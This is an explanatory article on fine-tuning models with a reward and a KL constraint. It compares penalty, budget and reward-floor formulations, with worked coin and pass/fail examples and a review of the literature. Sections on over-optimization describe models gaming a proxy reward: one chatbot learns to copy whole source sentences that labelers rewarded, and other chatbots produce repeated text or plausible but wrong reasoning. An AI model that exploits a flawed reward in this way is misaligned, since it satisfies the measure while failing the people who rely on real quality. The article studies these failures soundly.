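# Reward and imitation in training: which should be the objective and which the constraint

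## The two ways to combine a reward with a reference

Developers often train an existing machine learning system further so that it scores well on some measure of success while staying close to existing behaviour, such as recordings of people or the output of an earlier version of the system. These two goals usually conflict. A developer can either seek the highest score within a limit on how far the system may move from the existing behaviour, or seek the closest match to that behaviour that still reaches a required score. Chatbot training mostly uses the first method, and some work in robotics uses the second.

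### Policies, rewards and references

A policy (π) is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the thermostat example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A reward (r) is a number that scores what the policy does. In this example, the reward is 1 while the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its average reward, E[r].

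For a chatbot, the situation is the user's message and the action is a whole reply, which usually receives a single score. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, so developers show people several replies to the same message, ask which is best, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choice.

A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour. For example, in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot to imitate motion-capture recordings of a real dog. The reference policy (π_ref) is the behaviour that the model being trained should stay close to. It can be the demonstrations themselves, a model fitted to them, or the model before reinforcement learning. For chatbots, it is most often a frozen copy of the model after it has learned from examples to answer questions.

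Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) argued in *Sequence Tutor* for using both a reward and a reference, because hand-written rewards are often incomplete and data are often biased, so neither should be fully trusted. They started with a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. Its tunes wandered without a theme and repeated notes too often. Rules of music theory could correct such faults, but no set of rules captures everything that makes a tune pleasant. So they rewarded the network for following the rules and penalized it for moving away from what it had learned from real music. Listeners found the resulting tunes significantly more pleasing.

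### KL divergence

Fidelity, or closeness to the reference, needs a measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, where the outputs are sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

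Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, has an example with only two outcomes. The reference is a fair coin. The policy is a biased coin that lands heads 27% of the time. Then

KL = 0.27 · log(0.27/0.5) + 0.73 · log(0.73/0.5) ≈ −0.17 + 0.28 = 0.11 nats.

A fair coin would have a divergence of 0, and a coin that never lands heads would have a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the two coins swap roles, so that the average is over tosses of the fair coin, the divergence is infinite, because the fair coin sometimes lands heads and the other coin gives heads zero probability. KL therefore depends on direction, unlike an ordinary distance. In the direction used above, the penalty is large when a policy produces outputs that are rare under the reference, and infinite when it produces outputs the reference never does. The penalty for dropping outputs is fairly small,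 since a policy can stop producing half of the reference's outputs, measured by probability, and have a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

A chatbot has too many possible replies to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. As Lambert describes it, the model in training writes a reply, and both it and the frozen reference compute that reply's log-probability. The difference between the two numbers, averaged over many replies, approximates the KL divergence. A value of 10 nats means that the model in training makes its own replies about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the reference does, as a geometric mean.

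### Three problems

Todorov's coin becomes a decision problem if heads earns a reward of −1 and tails earns 0. A fair coin then earns −0.5 on average, and the designer wants to raise that average while keeping the coin close to fair. There are three common ways to formalize this goal.

The first puts a fixed price on divergence:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The designer chooses β, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference, but not the final reward or divergence, which result from training. Training moves the model away from the reference as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty. For example, suppose the reference is a fair coin and tails earns 1 more unit of reward than heads. With β = 1, the best coin lands heads 27% of the time. It gains 0.23 in average reward over the fair coin and has a penalty of 0.11. A coin that never landed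 heads would gain 0.5 but have a penalty of 0.69, which is worse than keeping the fair coin.

The second sets a KL budget, d:

maximize E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ d

Here the designer sets how far the policy may move from the reference, and the optimizer gets as much reward as it can within that limit, even if the last nat of divergence adds very little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) formulate language model training this way and describe a preset divergence budget as the consensus recipe against over-optimization, which the next subsection explains. The penalty and the budget are both versions of the reward-objective form.

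The third turns the problem round and sets a reward floor, c:

minimize KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[r] ≥ c

In the imitation-objective form, the designer sets a minimum reward, and the optimizer looks among the policies that meet it for the one closest to the reference. Reward above the minimum doesn't improve the objective. The designer doesn't set how far the policy moves from the reference, and it may move a long way if the minimum is high.

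With β = 1, d = 0.11 and c = −0.27, all three problems have the same coin as their solution, and this agreement doesn't depend on using coins as the example.

Chatbots are the most familiar example of using a penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built an early precursor from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to increase the predicted score minus β times the log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's. After training on 5,000 such comparisons, people asked to choose the happier continuation picked the tuned model's text over the original's 88% of the time.

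A reward floor suits a robot that should move like an animal but still go where its operator sends it. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk sideways on command, although its demonstrations showed mostly forward trotting. They maximized resemblance to the demonstrations while requiring task performance to stay above a chosen fraction of the best level that training had reached. They measured resemblance with a learned style score instead of KL, but imitation was the objective and reward the constraint, as in the third problem.

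### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimization

The reward that training optimizes is rarely what its designers care about. A reward model estimates human preferences from limited data. Its score is the proxy reward, and what the designers actually want is the true reward. At first the two tend to rise together. But if training pushes the proxy far enough, the policy moves into outputs where the estimate is inaccurate, and the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score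 rose and then fell. In deployed chatbots the symptoms can be obvious. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

Human judgement can itself be a poor proxy. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, in 98% of cases for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries of those articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. The copied sentences were usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They concluded that the labelers had judged something other than the quality the researchers meant to teach.

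### A short history

The idea of penalising departure from a default comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. In Todorov's version, the reference is whatever the system does when nobody steers it, such as a random walk over a network, and the penalty is the KL divergence of the steered behaviour from that reference. This penalty was attractive because it makes the equation for the best course of action linear, so a computer can solve it with far less computation. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, named the family KL control and showed that finding the best policy amounts to a problem in statistical inference.

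An older, related problem minimizes the divergence and treats the required result as a constraint. It goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who looked for the most probable path of moving particles. *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* presents the modern form, which is to find the process with the least KL divergence from the free motion among all processes that meet the required conditions at the start and the end.

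Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to trained networks, which changed the purpose of the reference. In a physical system, the passive drift used as a reference is only a convenient baseline, but a network trained on real melodies contains knowledge that its developers want to keep. Ziegler and colleagues then used the penalty to train language models on human preferences. In some runs they were already mixing the two forms, adjusting β during training so that the divergence settled at a chosen value, which was 10 nats for the happy continuations. According to Lambert, a KL penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

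The floor on reward has a separate origin in constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a standard model of acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. In the constrained kind, the designer has several rewards or costs, optimizes one and sets limits on the others. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that if any policy satisfies M constraints, some best policy needs at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With a single floor, some best policy therefore needs to randomize between two actions in at most one situation. A KL term, by contrast, keeps the policy random wherever the reference is random, as with the coin. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers the subject at length, and the quantities that a controller has to balance in it include delay, loss and throughput. Researchers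 in safe reinforcement learning later used the framework to enforce safety limits, and Wen and colleagues adopted it from that field to make a robot's task the constraint and its style the objective.

### Why the choice could matter

If suitable settings make the three problems agree, it may not matter which quantity is the objective. Some experimental evidence supports this. In runs by Gao and colleagues, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would have, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to other training settings.

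But a designer has to choose the settings before knowing which ones would agree. In the coin example, someone might record each heads as −2 by mistake and leave β, d and c unchanged.

| Problem | Setting | Heads, at a reward of −1 | Heads, at a reward of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 1 | 27% | 12% |
| KL budget | d = 0.11 | 27% | 27% |
| Reward floor | c = −0.27 | 27% | 13.5% |

Under the penalty, avoiding heads now counts for twice as much while the penalty for moving away from fairness is unchanged, so the coin moves much further from fair. The budget allows the same movement as before. Under the floor, the coin can land heads only half as often, because each heads now uses up twice as much of the allowance. The same error therefore leads to different policies, but a budget is not always the safer choice, since a mistake in d would have affected only the budget.

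The purpose of the reference also matters. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for their KL term, two of which have different implications. One was to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. For that purpose, staying close to the reference is only a safeguard, and a designer who trusts the reward within some range has no reason to stop the policy from using all of it. The other was that the labelers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wanted those qualities too, but the reward did not measure them, so any divergence beyond what the style required risked losing them.

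## Why the two forms often give the same policy

The penalty, the budget and the floor gave the same coin because their solutions all have one shape. Each solution takes the reference, multiplies the probability of every output y by exp(λ r(y)), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

Z(λ) = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) = E_ref[exp(λ r)]

This is the tilted distribution. At λ = 0 it is the reference, and as λ grows, probability shifts toward high-reward outputs. The three problems differ in how they set λ. With a penalty, λ is 1/β, while with a budget or a floor, it is whatever value makes the policy meet the limit exactly.

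### Solving the three problems

A Lagrangian turns a problem with constraints into one without them, by adding each constraint to the objective with a weight, its Lagrange multiplier. The penalty form has only one constraint, that the probabilities add up to 1. With ν as the multiplier of that constraint, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + ν (Σ π(y) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

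r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + ν = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Exponentiating both sides gives the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. For the coin with β = 1, heads has weight 0.5 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184 and tails has weight 0.5, so the coin lands heads 0.184/0.684 ≈ 27% of the time.

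For the reward floor, the objective is the divergence and the constraint is E[r] ≥ c:

L = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ (E[r] − c), with λ ≥ 0

Hold λ fixed for a moment. Minimizing L over policies is then the penalty problem again, with the sign reversed and everything divided by β = 1/λ, so the minimizer is p_λ. Putting p_λ back into L leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

g(λ) = λc − log E_ref[exp(λ r)]

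Every value of g is a lower bound on the divergence needed to meet the floor. If a policy meets the floor, the term subtracted in L is zero or positive, so L is no larger than the policy's divergence, and g(λ) is the smallest value L can take. Strong duality means that the highest of these bounds equals the smallest divergence of any policy that meets the floor. With the coin's floor of −0.27, g is 0 at λ = 0, about 0.08 at λ = 0.5, 0.11 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 2. The peak of 0.11 nats is the divergence of the 27% coin.

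The slope of g at λ is c minus the average reward of p_λ. At the peak the slope is zero, so the tilted distribution's average reward is exactly c. If the reference's average reward is already above c, g decreases from λ = 0 onward, so the best λ is 0 and the solution is the reference. This pattern is called complementary slackness, and it means that either the policy's average reward equals the floor c, or the floor is slack and its multiplier is zero.

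Strong duality holds here because KL is convex in the policy's probabilities, the average reward is linear in them, and some policy earns more than c. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used strong duality to solve a mixed problem, in which the model maximizes a helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty and must also beat the reference on safety scores by set margins. The dual function has one multiplier per safety requirement, and they estimated it from responses the reference had already written. They found the best multipliers first, then trained the model once on a weighted sum of the scores. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) likewise reduces a problem over every possible reply to a search for a single number.

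The Lagrangian of the budget form is E[r] − χ (KL(π‖π_ref) − d), which is the penalty form with χ in place of β, plus a constant. The solution is therefore a tilted distribution with λ = 1/χ, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives for a reward built from preferences. The value of χ is the one at which the divergence equals d.

There is also a proof without any calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, starts from an equation that holds for every policy π with a finite average reward and divergence:

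KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖π_ref) + λ (E_π[r] − E_{p_λ}[r])

This follows from taking the logarithm of p_λ and averaging under π. The only other fact we need is that KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let λ be positive, and let p_λ have average reward c and divergence d.

- **Floor.** If π earns at least c, the last term is zero or positive, so π has a divergence of at least d.
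- **Budget.** If π has a divergence of at most d, the last term cannot be positive, so π earns at most c.
- **Penalty.** Dividing by λ and rearranging gives E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = c − βd − β KL(π‖p_λ), which is largest when π = p_λ.

In all three cases, only p_λ itself reaches the best value, so the solution is unique.

### The frontier of reward against KL

Each positive λ gives an average reward and a divergence for p_λ. These pairs form a curve called the frontier. For any point on it, no policy has a higher average reward at the same divergence, or a lower divergence at the same average reward.

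*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this curve for any bounded reward. As λ increases from 0, the average reward rises from the reference's average towards the highest reward available, and the divergence rises from 0. The average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under p_λ, so it keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. Every floor strictly between the reference's average and the maximum therefore matches exactly one λ, and so one penalty and one budget.

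If reward is on the vertical axis and KL on the horizontal, the frontier is steepest at the reference and flattens as it rises, so the first nats of divergence add the most reward. A penalty selects the point where the slope is β, measured in reward per nat. A budget selects the point where KL is d, and a floor selects the point where reward is c.

Close to the reference, the gain in average reward is about √(2 · Var · KL), where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite chatbot experiments in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and write that their theory doesn't yet explain this. The square-root rule may help explain it, since the rule holds along the whole frontier if the reference's rewards are normally distributed.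 But a model partway through training need not be on the frontier, so this is at best part of the explanation.

### Outputs with equal reward

Dividing the tilted probability of one output by that of another removes Z:

p_λ(y₁)/p_λ(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the reference. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 50 times as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn full marks. The optimal policy then still uses algebra 50 times as often, whatever β is. This holds whether the designer made reward or fidelity the objective.

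GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the same property as a defect because they want a model to produce many different good answers. Lowering β doesn't make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one, but it does magnify small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which the paper's project page gives as an example of a low penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by e¹⁰, about 22,000. They keep the form of the problem and change the reward. They raise the reward of a good but rare answer by β · log(π_ref(frequent)/π_ref(rare)) above that of a frequent good one, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

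Some additional constraints also preserve the ratios. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) maximize reward minus a KL penalty while requiring the model to express opposing perspectives in proportions close to chosen targets. The solution changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each perspective unchanged. They also prove that a suitable penalty on the proportions gives the same unique policy as the constraint.

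### A pass/fail example

Many rewards take only two values. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematical answer is right or wrong. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the quantities on the frontier have simple formulas, which Dymetman works out. Let a be the share of the reference's outputs that pass and μ the share required by the floor. Then

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − a)/a)

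KL = μ · log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − a))

If the reference passes 10% of the time and the floor is 90%, both terms of λ are ln 9, so λ = 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39 and β = 1/λ ≈ 0.23. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats. Since exp(2 ln 9) = 81, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 · 81 = 9. Each passing output therefore becomes 81/9 = 9 times as likely as it was under the reference, and each failing output becomes one ninth as likely.

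Suppose the designer instead limits the divergence to 1.76 nats and asks for the highest pass rate. A policy with pass rate μ has a divergence of at least the amount in the formula, and above 10% that amount rises with μ. The highest pass rate within the limit is therefore the one at which the formula gives 1.76, which is 90%. As before, the policy that reaches 90% with the least divergence makes every passing output 9 times as likely. A penalty of 0.23 also leads to this policy.

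The matching settings depend on the reference, however. Here is the same floor with three different references:

| Reference's pass rate | λ for a 90% floor | Matching β | KL cost in nats | Pass rate if β stays at 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.39 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 98.8% |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the reference already meets the reward floor, so it is the solution to the floor problem. A penalty with β = 0.23 would still change the model, because any change that adds more than β of reward per nat of KL divergence improves the penalized objective.

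Requiring every output to pass gives the filtered distribution, which is the reference with its failing outputs removed and the rest scaled up. If 10% of the reference's outputs pass, each passing output becomes 10 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. No positive β produces exactly this policy, but the tilted distribution approaches it as β shrinks towards zero.

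### Decisions over many steps

A chatbot's reply can count as a single output, but a robot or a software agent acts, observes what happens and acts again. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same algebra to trajectories, or sequences of steps, and finds that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty means minimizing the KL divergence to a tilted distribution over trajectories. If outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent may be unable to produce that distribution. Suppose it can take a bet that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, or decline and receive 0.5, and the reference policy does each half of the time. With λ = 2, the agent would bet 61% of the time and win 88% of its bets under the tilted distribution. But the agent can't change the odds, and betting earns the same on average as declining, so its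 best policy under the penalty is still to bet half of the time.

The three problems nevertheless match in such a world. A policy can be described by its visit frequencies, which are how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. The average reward is linear in these frequencies because it is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The rules that connect the frequencies are also linear, since an agent can enter a situation only as often as its earlier actions lead there. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that an entropy or KL penalty turns the problem into a linear program with one additional term, the entropy of the action given the situation. Because this entropy is concave in the frequencies and is being maximized, the problem is convex and strong duality works as before. *A unified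 view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) recommends this convex view for analysing and developing reinforcement learning algorithms.

The problem isn't convex in the action probabilities themselves. If an agent earns 1 for turning left twice and 0 otherwise, its average reward is the product of the probabilities of turning left at each step. Always turning left earns 1 and never turning left earns 0. The policy halfway between them turns left half of the time at each step and earns 0.25 on average, whereas a convex problem would guarantee at least 0.5. A neural network's parameters affect the action probabilities through many further non-linear steps, so the problem isn't convex in the parameters either. Training may therefore miss the solution even when the network can represent it. Dymetman trained a very small model of three-symbol sequences that could represent the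 filtered distribution exactly. With a low β, it still produced almost nothing but a few passing sequences, although starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) tested how closely Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, follows the formula. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it moved between twelve checkpoints of a physics solution. With so few options, Song and Zhu could estimate every probability directly, from 4,096 samples per starting point in each round. They used each probability's initial value and the reward to predict how it would change. Over eight rounds of training, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics task.

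The formula predicted the size of the changes less well. The models behaved as if β were 3.0 to 3.5 times its nominal value, because they had not been trained for enough updates to reach the optimum. Song and Zhu estimated this factor from the same runs, so the correlations are stronger evidence for the predicted pattern of changes than for their predicted size.

They also replaced the reference with the latest model after every round. The exponents of successive tilts add, so m rounds at a penalty of β₀, each trained to its optimum, are equivalent to one round at β₀/m from the original reference. With β₀ = 0.375, the nominal penalty relative to the original model had fallen to 0.047 by the eighth round, although the setting had not changed.

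### Bayesian updating and information projection

Korbak and colleagues read the tilted distribution as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, the belief held before any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. In the pass/fail example, the prior odds of passing are 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by 81 to give posterior odds of 9 to 1. On this reading, training with a KL penalty is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a given model can represent.

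They use this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. They point out that maximizing reward alone, even a perfect reward, puts all of the probability on the best-scoring output, which leaves an undesirable model that can write only one text. Methods that minimize a different divergence to a target distribution are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet work about as well as KL-penalized training. They conclude that the penalized method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

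The Bayesian reading is useful because it separates two ways to fail. A designer can choose the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. But reward is only loosely comparable to evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data determine how strong the evidence is, whereas here the designer sets its strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little guidance on such settings. Replacing the reference after each round, as Song and Zhu did, amounts to counting the same evidence again.

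Information projection is a geometric reading, and it starts from the floor. The projection of the reference onto a set of distributions is the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence from the reference, much as the foot of a perpendicular is the closest point on a line. If the set contains every policy with average reward c, the projection is p_λ. The last term in Dymetman's identity is then zero, which leaves a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem:

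KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖p_λ) + KL(p_λ‖π_ref)

With the same 10% reference, a policy could reach 90% by using only a tenth of the passing outputs, measured by probability, in their original proportions. Its divergence from the reference would be 3.83 nats. Any policy that passes 90% of the time must diverge by at least 1.76 nats. The other 2.07 nats are this policy's divergence from p_λ, and they come entirely from discarding passing outputs it could have kept.

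In the first reading, the reward is used to adjust the reference policy, while in the second, the reference is used to choose among policies that earn enough reward. Both describe the same distribution, so an ideally trained model behaves the same under either objective when the settings match.

### Conditions for the match

The floor must lie strictly between the reference's average reward and the highest reward available. If it is below the reference's average, the solution is the reference itself, which no finite β reproduces unless all outputs have the same reward. If it equals the maximum, the solution is the filtered distribution, which the penalty only approaches. A budget can also be too large. With the 10% reference, a policy can always pass at a divergence of only 2.30 nats, so a budget of 3 nats is slack. Many policies then reach the maximum within the budget, including one that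 drops almost half of the passing outputs by probability, and all of them solve the budget problem equally well. A floor of 100% selects the filtered distribution, because fidelity is still the objective once the reward reaches its maximum.

The average of exp(r/β) under the reference must be finite, as Dymetman notes. This always holds for rewards with an upper limit but may fail for rewards without one. If the probability that the reference's reward exceeds t is e⁻ᵗ, then a penalty with β at or below 1 has no solution, because moving further from the reference always adds more reward than penalty. Every reward floor above the reference's average reward still has a solution, with a matching β above 1.

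The three problems give the same policy only if they also measure fidelity in the same way. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, stress that no measure of closeness is the natural one and that each leads to a different solution. KL(π‖π_ref) gives the exponential solution. For the reversed direction, KL(π_ref‖π), *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a solution proportional to π_ref(y)/(k − r(y)), where k is a constant larger than every reward. A penalty, a budget and a floor that all use the reversed direction still share a policy, but it generally differs from the one KL(π‖π_ref) gives. Pass/fail rewards are an exception. A 90% floor gives the same policy in either direction, although for the 10% reference the matching β is 0.11 in the reversed direction instead of 0.23.

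When a model answers many prompts, the floor has to be on its average pass rate across them. Huang and colleagues' dual function averages over prompts this way and uses one multiplier for all of them. Suppose the reference passes 10% of the time on half of the prompts (the hard ones) and 50% on the rest (the easy ones). A floor of 90% on the average then gives λ ≈ 3.74, and the model passes 82% of the time on the hard prompts and 98% on the easy ones. Requiring 90% on each prompt separately would take λ = 4.39 for the hard prompts and 2.20 for the easy ones, and no single β gives both values.

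Finally, the designer must be free to choose any distribution, or at least any mixture of the available ones. With a network of limited size, the designer lacks that freedom, and the network may collapse onto a few outputs. Suppose training can produce only three policies: the reference, with a reward of 0, a second with a reward of 0.3 at 1 nat, and a third with a reward of 1 at 2 nats. A reward floor of 0.3 selects the second policy, and so does a budget of 1 nat. No penalty selects it, because it beats the reference only if β is below 0.3 and beats the third only if β is above 0.7. If mixtures were available, tossing a coin between the reference and the third policy would earn 0.5 for at most 1 nat, so the second policy would not be on the frontier.

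## Setting the penalty, the budget or the floor, and holding it during training

Matching settings depend on the reference's pass rate, which differs from prompt to prompt. A setting chosen with one prompt in mind therefore means something different on prompts with other pass rates.

### One setting, two prompts

Suppose a training set has two prompts, and each answer earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reference passes 10% of the time on the hard prompt and 90% on the easy one. The designer looks only at the hard prompt and wants a 90% pass rate there. As before, a penalty of β = 0.23, a budget of 1.76 nats and a floor of 90% all give the same policy on that prompt. The table shows their effects on the easy prompt and adds a fourth option, a floor on the average of the two pass rates.

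| Setting | Hard prompt: pass rate, KL | Easy prompt: pass rate, KL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, β = 0.23 | 90%, 1.76 nats | 99.9%, 0.10 nats |
| Budget, 1.76 nats per prompt | 90%, 1.76 nats | 100%, between 0.11 and 1.76 nats |
| Floor, 90% per prompt | 90%, 1.76 nats | 90%, 0 nats |
| Floor, 90% on average | 80%, 1.37 nats | 99.7%, 0.09 nats |

Under the penalty, each passing answer to the easy prompt becomes 1.11 times as likely as before, while each failing answer becomes 73 times less likely. This is an improvement if the test is right, but if some good answers fail it, perhaps because of their formatting, those answers almost disappear. The floor on each prompt doesn't change how likely any answer to the easy prompt is.

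The budget is slack on the easy prompt, since removing every failing answer uses only 0.11 nats. The policy can use the other 1.65 nats. Suppose the reference gives its most likely correct answer 20% of the time. A policy that gives only that answer has a divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, which is within the budget, so it solves the budget problem as well as the filtered distribution does.

Dymetman gives a reason to expect training to end up at such a policy. A language model can repeat one answer by learning only one likely word at each position, but to keep all the correct answers in their original proportions, it has to coordinate its choices across positions. Dymetman tested this with a model that could look back only one symbol, on a task where nine of the 27 possible sequences passed. At β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. The weak penalty in that experiment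 still slightly favours variety, while a slack budget doesn't favour it at all.

With the floor on the average, a single multiplier of about 3.60 applies to both prompts. The easy prompt's surplus makes up for the hard prompt, which reaches only 80%. This achieves the 90% average with the least divergence, a mean of 0.73 nats compared with 0.88 for separate floors. Averaging is less desirable if the score measures safety, because very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Separate floors prevent it, but they require a multiplier for every prompt and enough samples to estimate every pass rate.

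A fixed penalty corresponds to a budget or floor set on the average across prompts. On these two prompts, β = 0.23 gives the same policy as a budget of 0.93 nats on the average divergence or a floor of 94.9% on the average pass rate.

### Floors that are too low or too high

If the reference model already meets the floor, training leaves it unchanged. A designer wants this if the floor is the performance the task needs, but it can surprise a team that reuses a 60% floor from an older model when its new reference already passes 70% of the time.

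A floor can also be infeasible, meaning that no policy reaches it. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 15% of the prompts, and the reference never produces the key's wrong answers. No policy with a finite divergence can then average more than 85%, so a 90% floor is out of reach. If M is the highest average reward that any policy can reach, the dual function g(λ) from the previous section is at least λ(c − M). When the floor c is above M, g rises forever and has no peak, so a training method that searches for the peak raises λ without limit.

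Where the key is wrong, every answer scores 0, so no value of λ changes the answers' relative probabilities. The other 85% of prompts are harmed because they share the same growing λ, and fidelity loses its influence on them. At best the model approaches the filtered distribution on those prompts, and at worst it memorizes one passing answer for each. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder version of this problem in chatbot training with floors set 10% too high. The KL term stopped affecting training, which pushed the proxy rewards past the point where they were useful.

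Unlike the floor, the budget and the penalty always have a solution. The reference satisfies any budget, and a penalty works with any bounded reward. With β = 0.23, the wrong answer key would have left the model's behavior on the affected prompts unchanged and had no effect on the other prompts.

A floor of exactly 100% also makes λ grow forever, because no finite λ produces the filtered distribution. Proofs about these methods therefore usually assume that some policy exceeds the floor by a positive margin (Slater's condition).

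### The scale of the reward

Suppose a pass earns 10 instead of 1 and the settings stay the same. As in the coin example, the budget still gives the same policy, but with the penalty, the policy moves further from the reference and passes practically 100% of the time on both prompts. A floor of 0.9 now requires a pass rate of only 9%. The reference policy already exceeds that on both prompts, so training returns it unchanged. To restore the original policies, the designer would have to multiply both β and the floor by 10.

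Adding 1 to every reward affects only the floor. Every answer then earns at least 1, and the 0.9 floor has no effect.

This matters most for learned reward models. People compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices determine the differences in reward between those replies but not the level of reward for the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt and subtracting 5 from the reward of every reply to another leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's outputs, which kept the scale consistent when they retrained it. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting margins over the reference's score, because any constant added to all replies to a prompt then cancels.

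A margin still needs a unit. A learned score has no natural unit but a pass rate does, so Dymetman recommends that developers specify the pass rate they want instead of β. Keeping β fixed across experiments with different reference models mixes up the target with the strength of the starting model.

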